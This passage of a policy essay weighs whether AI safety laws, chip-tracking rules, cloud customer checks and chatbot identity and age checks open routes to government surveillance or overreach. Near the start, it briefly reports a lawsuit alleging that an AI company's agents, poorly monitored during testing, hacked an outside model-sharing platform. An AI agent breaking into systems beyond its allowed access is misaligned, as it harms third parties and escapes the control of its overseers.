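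Whistleblowers could also give the government users' conversations. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety incidents if they report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general or a federal authority. An employee might attach conversations as proof, and officials may forward that report too. The report would also identify the employee, unless it was anonymous. The attorney general's annual report must protect the employee's confidentiality, but the act doesn't similarly protect a user whose conversation is in the employee's report. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

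Lawsuits can give the state much more information than any of these reports. *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI. Bonta claims that the company failed to secure and monitor models during testing and that, as a result, its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In such a case, the state can demand internal logs that SB 53 never mentions, though a judge can limit those demands. The state could bring many such cases without an AI safety law.

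In Europe, data protection law covers both the company that hands over a log and the Commission officials who receive it, so purpose limitation applies to both. The EU's voluntary code for developers suggests using privacy-preserving techniques to analyse a model's inputs and outputs after release. The United States has no federal privacy law as broad as Europe's, so an American safety law needs to include such limits itself.

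### The FRONTIER Act and its evaluators

In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It has provisions on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that for three years it would also override state laws on AI model development, and that nobody has formally introduced it.

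The same two members introduced a narrower bill in July. A statement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), describes it as part of the same framework. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in a House committee. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, but its sponsors could reintroduce it.

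The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and requires incident reports within 72 hours. It counts any theft of a model's weights as an incident, while the state laws count only thefts that lead to death or injury. Its main addition is that a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an outside evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator would report at least every six months on whether the developer keeps catastrophic risks acceptably low.

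To do this, evaluators could see "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and anything else they reasonably need. Developers could impose only narrow confidentiality rules to protect trade secrets and business information. The public version of a report could leave out personal data, so the drafters expected some reports to contain it. Commerce officials and the US attorney general could get the full report and its "supporting materials" on request, and the developer and evaluator would have to keep both for at least five years.

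Suppose an evaluator samples 10,000 flagged conversations to test how well a developer catches people who seek help with dangerous pathogens. Some will be from students, novelists and worried parents. If the sample goes into the supporting materials with account names attached, this clause lets the country's chief law enforcement officer ask for it without going to a judge. The bill's verification section also does not limit officials to using the sample to check the developer's safety work. This gap is easy to close, because the evaluator could test the filter just as well with the names removed.

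The bill would let officials raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not lower them, so they could release companies from the rules but could not use the thresholds to bring in smaller ones. But officials could also add new items to incident reports by regulation, and the bill does not bar them from requiring information about users.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out the limits on this power. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary makes a fresh finding. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Congress receives every order. Most of these safeguards were missing in June, when Lutnick used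 export law against Anthropic.

The bill would not rule out another nationality ban, though. An order may restrict a model's use by "particular persons or categories of persons", so it could create the same pressure for identity checks as Lutnick's order. According to the summary, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under this section. A secretary who wanted to avoid the hearing might therefore cite a different danger, such as foreign military intelligence.

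### Weaker and stronger proposals

Anthropic's draft bill would make it harder for the government to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk on the scale used in California's law, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). No other agency could suspend a model. Evaluators would register with the department but could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

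Someone who mainly fears overreach should like the court requirement, because a judge would see the evidence before the model went offline. Self-certification is less attractive, even to opponents of government power, because evaluators would handle the developer's internal records without first showing anyone that they can keep those records secure.

Under the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Reuters reported the deadline in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and added that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Because the audits are voluntary, they need no statute in which legislators could limit what the auditors may pass to the government. The companies' contracts with their auditors could include such limits, but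 outsiders may never see them. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration's separate framework for testing models was also still unpublished in October.

California's newest proposals would give officials much more control over companies. State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, SB 27, in December 2026. As Newsweek describes it, developers would publish a monthly account of how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and serving customers, which independent evaluators would check. Cal OES could cap the computing power a company spends on frontier research, require a minimum share for safety, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. A companion bill, the ASSURE Act, would let Cal OES suspend a model's training, use or release.

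The monthly account would need totals, not names. A company might report that 55 percent of its computing went to customers, and an evaluator could check this against the data centres' records without reading any conversations. The bill's real risk is overreach, because Cal OES, an emergency services agency, would decide how much research some of the world's largest companies may do. A cap set too low could stop harmless work along with dangerous work. Becker argues that the agency needs this power because AI's abilities are outpacing people's ability to control it. If that is right, a legislature would struggle to adjust the cap fast enough itself. The bill would guard better against overreach if it stated what evidence Cal OES needs before setting a cap and when the cap expires.

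### The state's own use of AI

Other critics object that AI safety laws restrain companies but leave the government free to use AI for surveillance. The wording of these laws gives the objection a good deal of support.

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. If a police force later uses a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the act applies. But it does not cover software that an intelligence agency buys only to analyse citizens' messages for national security.

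The AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for three purposes: finding missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must permit the use, and a judge or independent authority must approve it in advance. In urgent cases, officers can start at once and apply within 24 hours. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage, which fall under looser rules. The European Parliament had voted in 2023 for a complete ban on live use, but national governments insisted on the exceptions.

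These clauses do not themselves authorize surveillance, because police and intelligence agencies still need a basis in national law. But they mean the EU's best-known AI law gives citizens little protection where the state has the most power.

American safety laws have a similar gap. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer. The states have good reason for the exclusion, since the US Constitution sharply limits their power to regulate federal operations. Congress does not face that limit, so the exclusion in the FRONTIER Act is a choice. Removing it would do little about surveillance, however, because a catastrophic risk must involve at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage,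 and an agency could use AI to profile every American without causing either.

In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, an October paper for the Brennan Center, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" as well as public releases. SB 53 covers a developer's internal use by requiring summaries to Cal OES, but it doesn't require them from an agency that runs the same model on classified computers. EFF wants protections in place before governments adopt AI. In *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans' Rights from Government AI*, Richman (2026) summarized Guariglia's message to Congress as a demand for "strong and clear safeguards" whenever governments adopt powerful AI.

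In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) warns from a libertarian perspective that the government's power to punish AI companies has "few clear limits" and puts protected speech at risk. Toh and EFF focus mainly on how officials use AI, while Londoño focuses on how officials treat AI companies, but all three want legal limits on the government.

This criticism is compatible with the fear that safety laws enable surveillance, but it calls for a different remedy. Repealing SB 53 would not stop any police force from using AI. A law that stopped agencies from buying personal data from brokers, or required a warrant to search it with AI, would do far more for privacy. Lawmakers have good reason to pass such a law, but its absence does not justify letting developers keep their safety tests secret.

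### Which claims fit

The claim that safety rules for AI developers are a pretext has very little support. The duties in SB 53 closely match its stated aim, and its history also counts against a hidden one. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, had proposed a tougher bill in 2024 that required operators of large computing clusters to identify certain customers and keep records of them. The governor vetoed it. SB 53 has no such requirement, and a sponsor who wanted the customer records would have had little reason to pursue a law without them. Among the current proposals, White reports that Bonta is backing Becker's bill along with a ban on selling sensitive personal data for AI training, and someone seeking more surveillance would not choose to support that ban.

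Overreach is the most serious concern about the stronger proposals and about the EU's existing power to withdraw models from the market. Whether it happens will depend on how officials use their discretion, though SB 53 gives them very little.

Function creep is a better objection to these rules than built-in surveillance, because a channel for reports about companies could later be used for reports about their users. Eurodac expanded in a similar way, from a tool for sorting asylum claims to one that police could search. Cal OES will have a secure way to receive confidential reports from AI developers, and a later legislature could expand the definition of an incident to include any user who seems to be planning a crime. American banks, casinos and other financial businesses already have a comparable duty, and together send the government more than four million reports of suspicious activity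 a year.

That could happen, but SB 53 adds only a little to the risk. A system for reporting users would depend on conversation logs and on filters that detect suspicious users, and the large developers already have both for their own reasons. A legislature that wanted those users' names could demand them without SB 53, and setting up a new web form would be the easiest part of the work. In California, the legislature would also have to vote openly for the change.

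The risk is greater in New York, where the new office can add reporting duties without a vote by legislators. Those duties must serve the act's purpose of safety and transparency, but an official could argue that a list of accounts banned for dangerous requests does so. A developer could challenge this in court but might not bother, because the secrets revealed would be its customers' rather than its own.

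The FRONTIER Act would add the most danger, since it would put copies of internal records in evaluators' files and let the attorney general ask for them. Three changes would remove most of this danger. Evaluators should receive users' conversations only with identities removed, unless they can show that a test requires the identities. Incident reports should name a user only when this is necessary to prevent or investigate serious harm. Officials should be able to use the material only to oversee the developer or respond to the incident, and should need a warrant for any other use. None of these changes would stop an evaluator from testing a model or a secretary from suspending one, so Obernolte and Trahan could accept them with almost no harm to their stated aim. If they refused without a good reason, the charge of pretext would be worth reconsidering.

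## Tracking chips and checking cloud customers

Rules for AI developers work only if officials know who the developers are. A laboratory that trains a model on smuggled chips, or on computers rented through a shell company, won't file safety reports. American lawmakers and officials have therefore proposed some rules that would make exporters check where their AI chips end up, and others that would make cloud companies find out who rents their machines. Critics call both surveillance, although the cloud rules would produce information about people and the chip rules mostly about equipment.

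### The Chip Security Act

The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers still get them there. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, reported in September that Nvidia chips were reaching China through Southeast Asian middlemen and university purchases. *The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports tracking, cites an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls, has far too few resources to follow them all, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

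Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill, in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), would have required every exported AI chip to have a way to verify its location. Exporters would have had to tell BIS if they had "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The bill would also have required Commerce to study two measures more intrusive than location checks: checking what work a chip was doing, and changing how illicitly acquired chips function.

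The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version in March 2026, by a vote of 42 to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). On June 28 Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a further version as an addition to the annual defence bill. It accepts several kinds of check:

- regular audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be
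- regular statements by an American or other trusted company that it still controls the chips
- an exchange of signals between the chip and a server in a known location
- any other method that Commerce considers reliable enough

Commerce would choose among them and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. Rehman (2026) pointed out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that if audits are predictable, a company can move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for that reason.

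The reporting duties also changed. Commerce's final rule "may include" a requirement that companies tell BIS whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, once they have had reasonable time to investigate or repair the fault. That is a lower bar than credible information of smuggling. Commerce could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current end-user, and demand information for it from anyone who helps to design, make, sell, guard or distribute the chips. The Congressional Budget Office noted in its estimate for the March version, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), that companies that need no export licence would also have to answer such requests.

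The amendment covers only data-centre chips, so it excludes gaming computers, and it does not require checks on chips inside the United States.

The Act is close to becoming law. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on December 9 that the House's final version of the defence bill included it, and that Congress was likely to pass the bill within days. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) had released the negotiated text the day before. Negotiators may have changed the June wording, so it is worth checking any particular clause against the final text.

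### How a chip can prove where it is

"Chip tracking" usually refers to the exchange of signals. It relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It does not use GPS, which smugglers can fake and which works badly indoors.

1. A landmark, a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key in its hardware and sends it back. Because the number is new each time, nobody can replay an old answer.
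3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that the right chip replied, and notes how long the reply took.
4. The landmark works out the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. Other landmarks do the same. The chip must be somewhere inside all the resulting circles.

The calculation in the fourth step is:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. Light travels about 300 kilometres in 1 millisecond, so if a reply takes that long, the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 100 kilometres. Using 150 kilometres is still safer, in case part of the route is by radio. The time the chip takes to produce its signature makes the circle larger than necessary, but never too small.

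Suppose a company has a licence to use a chip in Singapore. If a landmark there gets a reply from the chip in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres. If a smuggler had moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would have taken more than 17 milliseconds even over a perfect connection. Dorsey (2026) explains in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that attackers can add delay to a signal but can't remove any, so they can make a nearby chip look far away but not the reverse.

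A slow reply, however, proves very little. If the answer takes 50 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 7,500 kilometres from Singapore, a range that includes all of China. The chip might have been smuggled, or a legitimate data centre might have a congested network. This matters for the June amendment because a duty to report every failed confirmation would also send BIS the names of companies with bad connections. The time allowed for repairs should remove many of these cases if Commerce makes it long enough.

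The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, since a cheap computer in Singapore could then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. But the method is inexpensive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

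In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, questioned whether the checks would work, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the Act who once designed chips, said Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster is right, the technical objection was partly a way to avoid a rule that could reduce the industry's sales, a charge that defenders of AI regulation often make.

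A successful check shows that a chip was in a certain region at a certain time. Sales records may show who owns it. The check does not reveal who is using the chip, what program is running or what data it is processing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington policy group that opposes the bill, gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which might be part of Google's cloud or might be used by a Chinese shell company to train a model. The group cites this as a reason to doubt that tracking will work, but it also means that tracking reveals little about the people using the chips.

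A phone's location reveals much more about a person than a chip's does, because one person carries the phone to work, to the doctor and home again. A data-centre chip sits in a rack and may serve thousands of people, who can be far away. The end-user record is a greater privacy risk than the location check. Most of its entries would be companies, but it could also name a researcher abroad who owned a single server.

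### Security holes, shutdown and foreign distrust

Opponents of the Act worry more about how else the checking software might be used than about what the check reveals. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that manufacturers would sell the same chips to American and allied customers, including military ones. A hacker who found a flaw in the software might use it to locate or disable those chips.

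The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the software would use features already on the chips. Nvidia's recent chips can prove their identity and settings to a remote computer, and companies already collect data on their power use and temperature. The location software would run separately from the customer's work and under the owner's control. This is a good answer to the claim that the Act requires a hidden backdoor. Like any new software, though, it could have bugs, and a bug on millions of identical chips would be serious. A sensitive site could avoid the software if Commerce accepted audits instead.

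The fear of a remote shutdown has some basis in the bill's history. Before the bill appeared, Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting up. The 2025 text ordered a study of ways to alter smuggled chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* said the bill postponed its more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down, until officials had studied them.

The Action Fund says the Act now "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the wording is weaker. The June amendment only bars reading the section "to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that hinders a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside an approved area. The secretary may still be free to require one without being directed to. Another clause preserves the secretary's other powers under export law, much as Trump's voluntary testing order left export law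 available for use against Anthropic. Changing "direct" to "direct or authorize" would settle most of the question while hardly hindering the fight against smuggling.

The amendment also lets Commerce add "enhanced" mechanisms later without a new vote by Congress, and it tells officials to examine "any other method" of preventing unauthorized use. A critic who predicts function creep can point to that phrase, but the sponsors' record so far counts against a hidden plan. Between 2025 and 2026 they removed the two most intrusive studies, on checking a chip's workload and altering smuggled chips, and added that Commerce need not be directed to require hardware changes. Sponsors who secretly wanted to monitor AI work would probably have kept the workload study.

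The Action Fund has less support for its claim that location data "stays with companies unless there's a problem to report". Both the original bill and the June amendment let Commerce keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it, whether or not anyone suspects smuggling. The amendment applies export law's confidentiality rules to this information, but those rules mainly restrict disclosure to the public. No clause limits the record's use to catching smugglers or sets a deadline for deleting entries. A record of warehouses and data centres would do little harm to individuals, but if the sponsors intend what the fact sheet promises, they could add both limits.

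Foreign distrust is harder to resolve with better drafting. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, citing American proposals for tracking as a reason for concern. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. China may have wanted an excuse to promote its own chips, but customers in friendly countries could have similar doubts about hardware that reports to a foreign government. The Action Fund answers that the alternative is to block exports to any region where smuggling is common, which would drive those customers to Chinese suppliers faster. That argument is persuasive if Washington relaxes its export limits for buyers who accept the checks, but the June amendment only calls for recommendations from Commerce on doing so.

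### The Clipper chip

Opponents often compare chip tracking to the Clipper chip, the best-known American attempt to build government access into hardware. The National Security Agency developed it, and the Clinton administration announced it in April 1993. Clipper encrypted phone calls strongly enough to keep out ordinary eavesdroppers. But each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of it. During every call, the chip also sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, containing an encrypted copy of that call's key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves of the chip's key, use them to decrypt that call's key, and listen to the call.

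In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the receiving chip checked the access field with a code only 16 bits long, which has 65,536 possible values. A caller could try random fields until one passed, usually in under an hour. The call would then go through with full encryption, but the field would be useless to the police. Blaze had shown how callers could lock the government out, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law writes that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access" through the backdoor. Privacy advocates and technology companies already opposed Clipper for other reasons, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The government gave up on it within a few years.

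| | Clipper chip | Chip Security Act, June 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| What the government could learn | The content of private calls | Where a chip is and who its end-user is |
| Whom it affected | Anyone who used the phone | Owners of data-centre chips abroad, mostly companies |
| Who held the sensitive material | Two government agencies held the keys | Companies, though Commerce may keep a central record |
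| Hardware | A special encryption chip | No duty on Commerce to require hardware changes |
| Openness | Secret encryption method | Public law, with reports to Congress that may have classified annexes |
| Legal force | Officially voluntary | Compulsory for exports |

The comparison with Clipper fails on the most important point, because Clipper gave officials a way to hear what people said, while a location check has no access to a chip's work. The Action Fund is right about that, and also that a software update differs from a special chip with a built-in key.

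The analogy works better as a warning about design. In both cases, the government wants a feature that serves its own purposes and that many customers would not choose. If the feature has a flaw, every product that includes it has the same flaw. The Act is also compulsory for exporters, whereas Clipper was never compulsory for phone makers. Blaze's discovery matters too, but for a different reason than opponents suggest. It showed that users with enough motivation may find a way around the feature, as a smuggler would by extracting a chip's key, while everyone else still bears its risks.

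### Checking who rents the chips

A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip may be able to rent one in Malaysia over the internet. Location checks don't catch this because the chip never moves. To stop it, officials would need to know about the customer, so they have turned to know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

Section 4.2(c) of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to propose a rule under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce set its own criteria, this covered any model whose training needed more than 10^26 operations and a very large cluster of machines. The next paragraph of the order required Commerce to make foreign resellers of American cloud services verify their customers' identity. President Trump had signed a broader instruction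 to check foreign customers on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, because foreign hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets.

Commerce combined these instructions in a proposed rule in January 2024. Cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to collect, for each foreign customer:

- name and address
- method and source of payment, such as a card or account number
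- email address and phone number
- the internet addresses used to reach or manage the account, with the date and time of each access

Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. If a foreign customer trained a model of the kind described in section 4.2(c), the provider would also have had to report to Commerce within 15 days. The report would have covered the customer's identity, the estimated amount of computation, the expected dates of the training run and the customer's cybersecurity practices.

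This was clearly built-in surveillance. Many online shops already ask for the first three items. But the log of internet addresses is more intrusive, because over two years it can show where someone lives, works and travels. The definition of a cloud service was wide enough to include free trials, so a student in Brazil trying out a small server would have been covered along with a laboratory renting ten thousand chips.

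The rule would also have affected Americans, because a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for some evidence, as Anthropic discovered when Lutnick banned foreigners from using its models. The rule let each provider choose how to check. A billing address might have been enough for most customers, but a foreign hacker can easily give a false one, and any check strict enough to catch the hacker would have been stricter for Americans too.

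The coverage was wide because hackers often rent small, cheap servers, so a rule against hacking that covered only large customers would miss most of them. That reason doesn't apply to AI training. At the 4 × 10^14 operations a second assumed earlier for a good chip, the 10^26 threshold takes about 70 million chip-hours. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A warning at one-tenth would come after 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the customer would already have spent $14 million, and a cloud company generally knows who its customers of that size are. A rule that applied only from that point would find large training runs about as well as the 2024 proposal, without covering the student in Brazil.

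Customers can evade a threshold by splitting their work among several providers. To catch them, providers would have to share customer lists with each other or with the government. This is Volokh's "enforcement need" slippery slope again, and it could lead to the central file that the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Ansari writes that the order "imposed" identity checks on providers, but it only told officials to propose them. The revocation removed the instruction about AI training but left Trump's own 2021 order in place, so Commerce still had grounds to require checks on foreign customers. It appears not to have completed the rule since. In May 2025 the department instead issued guidance warning cloud providers that they might need a licence if they knew a customer was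 training AI for weapons or military intelligence in countries such as China. This gives providers a reason to investigate their customers, even though no rule lists what they must collect.

Congress has considered two other approaches. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access. The bill doesn't need an identity clause to have much the same effect as one, because a provider can't refuse Chinese customers without finding out who they are. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in June, which would let providers voluntarily report to the Commerce Department any suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

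Even a voluntary reporting system could weaken privacy protections. American law generally forbids cloud companies to give customer records to the government unless an exception applies, so a bill that invites voluntary reports may have to widen those exceptions. The effect on privacy depends on what counts as suspicion, which records a provider may attach, and whether a customer can ever learn of a mistaken report. A company that can report freely, and risks a penalty if it overlooks something, will probably report too much.

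### From location checks to workload monitoring

Ansari's survey covers other mechanisms besides location checks and customer checks. Ansari rates how close each one is to practical use, but not how much it exposes people. The table below uses the survey's descriptions to rank the mechanisms by that exposure, from least to most.

| Mechanism | What it exposes | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
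| Location check | The region a chip is in | Near-term, if done in software |
| Chip registry | Who has owned each chip, and where, over its lifetime | Near-term |
| Meter on the chip | How many operations the chip has performed | Needs research |
| KYC check | The names of customers, their owners and key staff, and their stated purpose | Near-term |
| Usage and billing records | How much each account computes, when and on what machines | In use now |
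| Workload classification | What kind of work each customer is probably doing | In use now with cooperative providers |

The exact order is debatable. A registry that named individual owners could expose more than a KYC check on a few large companies, and usage records without account names expose very little. The scale also measures only the exposure of people. Some proposed methods of proving how a company trained a model require saving copies of it at regular intervals. Those copies could reveal a developer's most valuable secrets without revealing anything about the public.

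The table leaves out off-switches because they need not expose any information. Ansari describes designs in which a chip stops working unless an authority keeps renewing its licence. A government could use this to cut off a company or a whole country without collecting any names. The risk is overreach, which privacy safeguards would not prevent.

Built-in surveillance normally begins with the KYC check, the first mechanism in the table that can't work without information about identifiable people. The three above it can run on serial numbers and company names. But a law can make surveillance begin earlier. If Commerce's record under the Chip Security Act lists individual end-users, that record is surveillance of those people, even though the location check itself is not.

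Collecting records of customers' activity is a bigger step than collecting their names. Officials would learn little from a list of a cloud company's biggest customers that they couldn't find in a business directory. If they can match the list to usage records, they can see that a particular laboratory doubled its computing in March or that a small charity has started working at night. Cloud companies already hold both kinds of data for billing and fraud prevention. A rule therefore adds little surveillance if it leaves the data where they are, but a great deal if it makes companies keep them longer, combine them or send them to an agency. The 2024 proposal moved in this direction by linking each customer's name to a log of every access.

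Workload classification goes furthest. Software guesses what a customer's machines are doing from signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari cites a test in which it recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Even at that accuracy, most flags can be wrong if the software checks every customer's work and few jobs are AI training. Suppose a provider runs 100,000 jobs, of which 1,000 are AI training, and the software is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds. It would correctly flag 950 training jobs and wrongly flag 4,950 of the others, so about five out of six flags would be mistakes. The software also can't tell dangerous training from harmless training. Someone would have to question the flagged customers or look at their files, and most of those customers would have been doing other work, such as running weather models or rendering films.

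Better technology might reduce the exposure. Some chips have a sealed area that can process data without letting even the chip's owner read it. In principle, a developer could use this to prove that a training run stayed below a legal threshold while revealing nothing else about it. Ansari finds that the current version does not work across many chips, and a frontier model needs thousands. Until that changes, a regulator who wants to know what customers are running would have to rely on methods that reveal more than the regulator needs. Counting chip-hours for very large customers avoids most of that problem. A broader scheme, such as the worldwide monitoring that some treaty proposals call for, would need much stronger evidence that the count is missing something dangerous.

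## Identity checks and monitoring of chatbot users

Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a failing marriage expects more privacy than a customer who spends $14 million on cloud computing, whose provider expects to know who they are. But chatbot companies already check some users' identities and ages and scan what people type. They do most of this by choice, so blaming an AI safety rule for it is often wrong. However, governments have informally encouraged some of it, and several bills would require parts of it.

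### Identity checks

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would ask some Claude users to prove who they are. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the request may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. The user photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

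A contractor, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images. Anthropic's staff can view them on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but Anthropic doesn't keep copies. It promises not to train models on the data and to share it with no one else unless valid legal process requires it.

Anthropic also promises to use the data only to confirm who someone is, "and not for any other purposes". The same document later allows uses that meet the company's "legal and safety obligations" and lets contractors use the data to prevent fraud. These uses may be reasonable, but they go beyond that promise. The document also gives no deadline for deleting the images.

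Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that Anthropic announced its work with Persona two months before the government's June export order, which barred foreigners from two Claude models. That timing contradicts some users' belief that the checks were a response to the order. An Anthropic engineer also said that the checks were unrelated to the two models and applied to only "a small subset of users". The checks would have been a poor way to enforce the ban, because most American driving licences don't show citizenship. Passports do, however, so a future nationality ban could give officials a reason to want these records.

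Gizmodo also reported that researchers had found Persona checking users' biometric data against government watchlists, and that the chat platform Discord then dropped its plans to work with Persona. If the researchers were right, people who thought they were only proving their age also went through a security screening.

Since April 2025, OpenAI has required developers who want some of its most advanced models to verify their organization with a government ID, and each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a newer OpenAI scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security researchers special access to the company's models. Individuals who want that access also have to identify themselves.

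No AI safety law required either company to do this. Identifying people before giving them a tool that can write attack code is also easier to justify than identifying everyone who wants help with an essay. Anthropic's "routine platform integrity checks" are more worrying because the phrase could cover almost anyone.

### Age checks

Claude is only for adults. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* explains that the company disables an account if it detects signs that the user may be under 18. The user can get the account back by proving they are an adult through a different contractor, Yoti. Yoti deletes the selfie or document as soon as it has checked the user's age, and tells Anthropic only whether the person passed.

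A company can also check age without anyone inspecting a document each time. An issuer, such as a government office, checks someone's age once and puts a signed digital token on their phone. The token states only that the holder is over 18, so the chatbot company doesn't learn the person's name. The company can check the signature without contacting the issuer, so the issuer doesn't learn which chatbot the person uses. If a phone showed the same token everywhere, companies could use it to track the holder across services. A good system uses each token only once, or sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the phone holds a valid token without revealing it.

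| Method | What the chatbot company learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID and selfie through Persona | Who the user is | Creates a store of documents that thieves or officials may want |
| Photo ID through Yoti | Pass or fail | Users have to trust Yoti to delete the document |
| Face estimate through Yoti | Pass or fail | Unreliable near the age limit |
| Digital token | That the user is over 18 | A teenager can borrow an adult's phone |
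| Age entered when setting up a device | An age bracket | People can lie |

Deleting the data collected for age checks matters because some of it has already leaked. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that hackers had accessed the ID photos of about 70,000 users through a contractor. Many of those users had sent the photos to appeal a decision about their age. Estimating age from a face avoids the need for documents, but in US government tests in 2024 even good software was wrong by about three years on average. Many 19-year-olds would therefore still need another way to prove their age.

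A law meant only for minors also affects adults, because a company must check every user's age to find the minors. The version of the GUARD Act that two senators introduced in October 2025 would require every chatbot user to open an account. It would also freeze existing accounts until their owners passed an age check that involved more than typing in a birth date.

The bill names government ID as one acceptable method, but it allows other reliable ones and requires companies to collect no more information than they need. A company could comply by accepting tokens that reveal only age. But many would probably ask for ID, because they already have contractors who can check it. Sponsors who want only to protect children could require companies to offer at least one method that doesn't reveal the user's identity.

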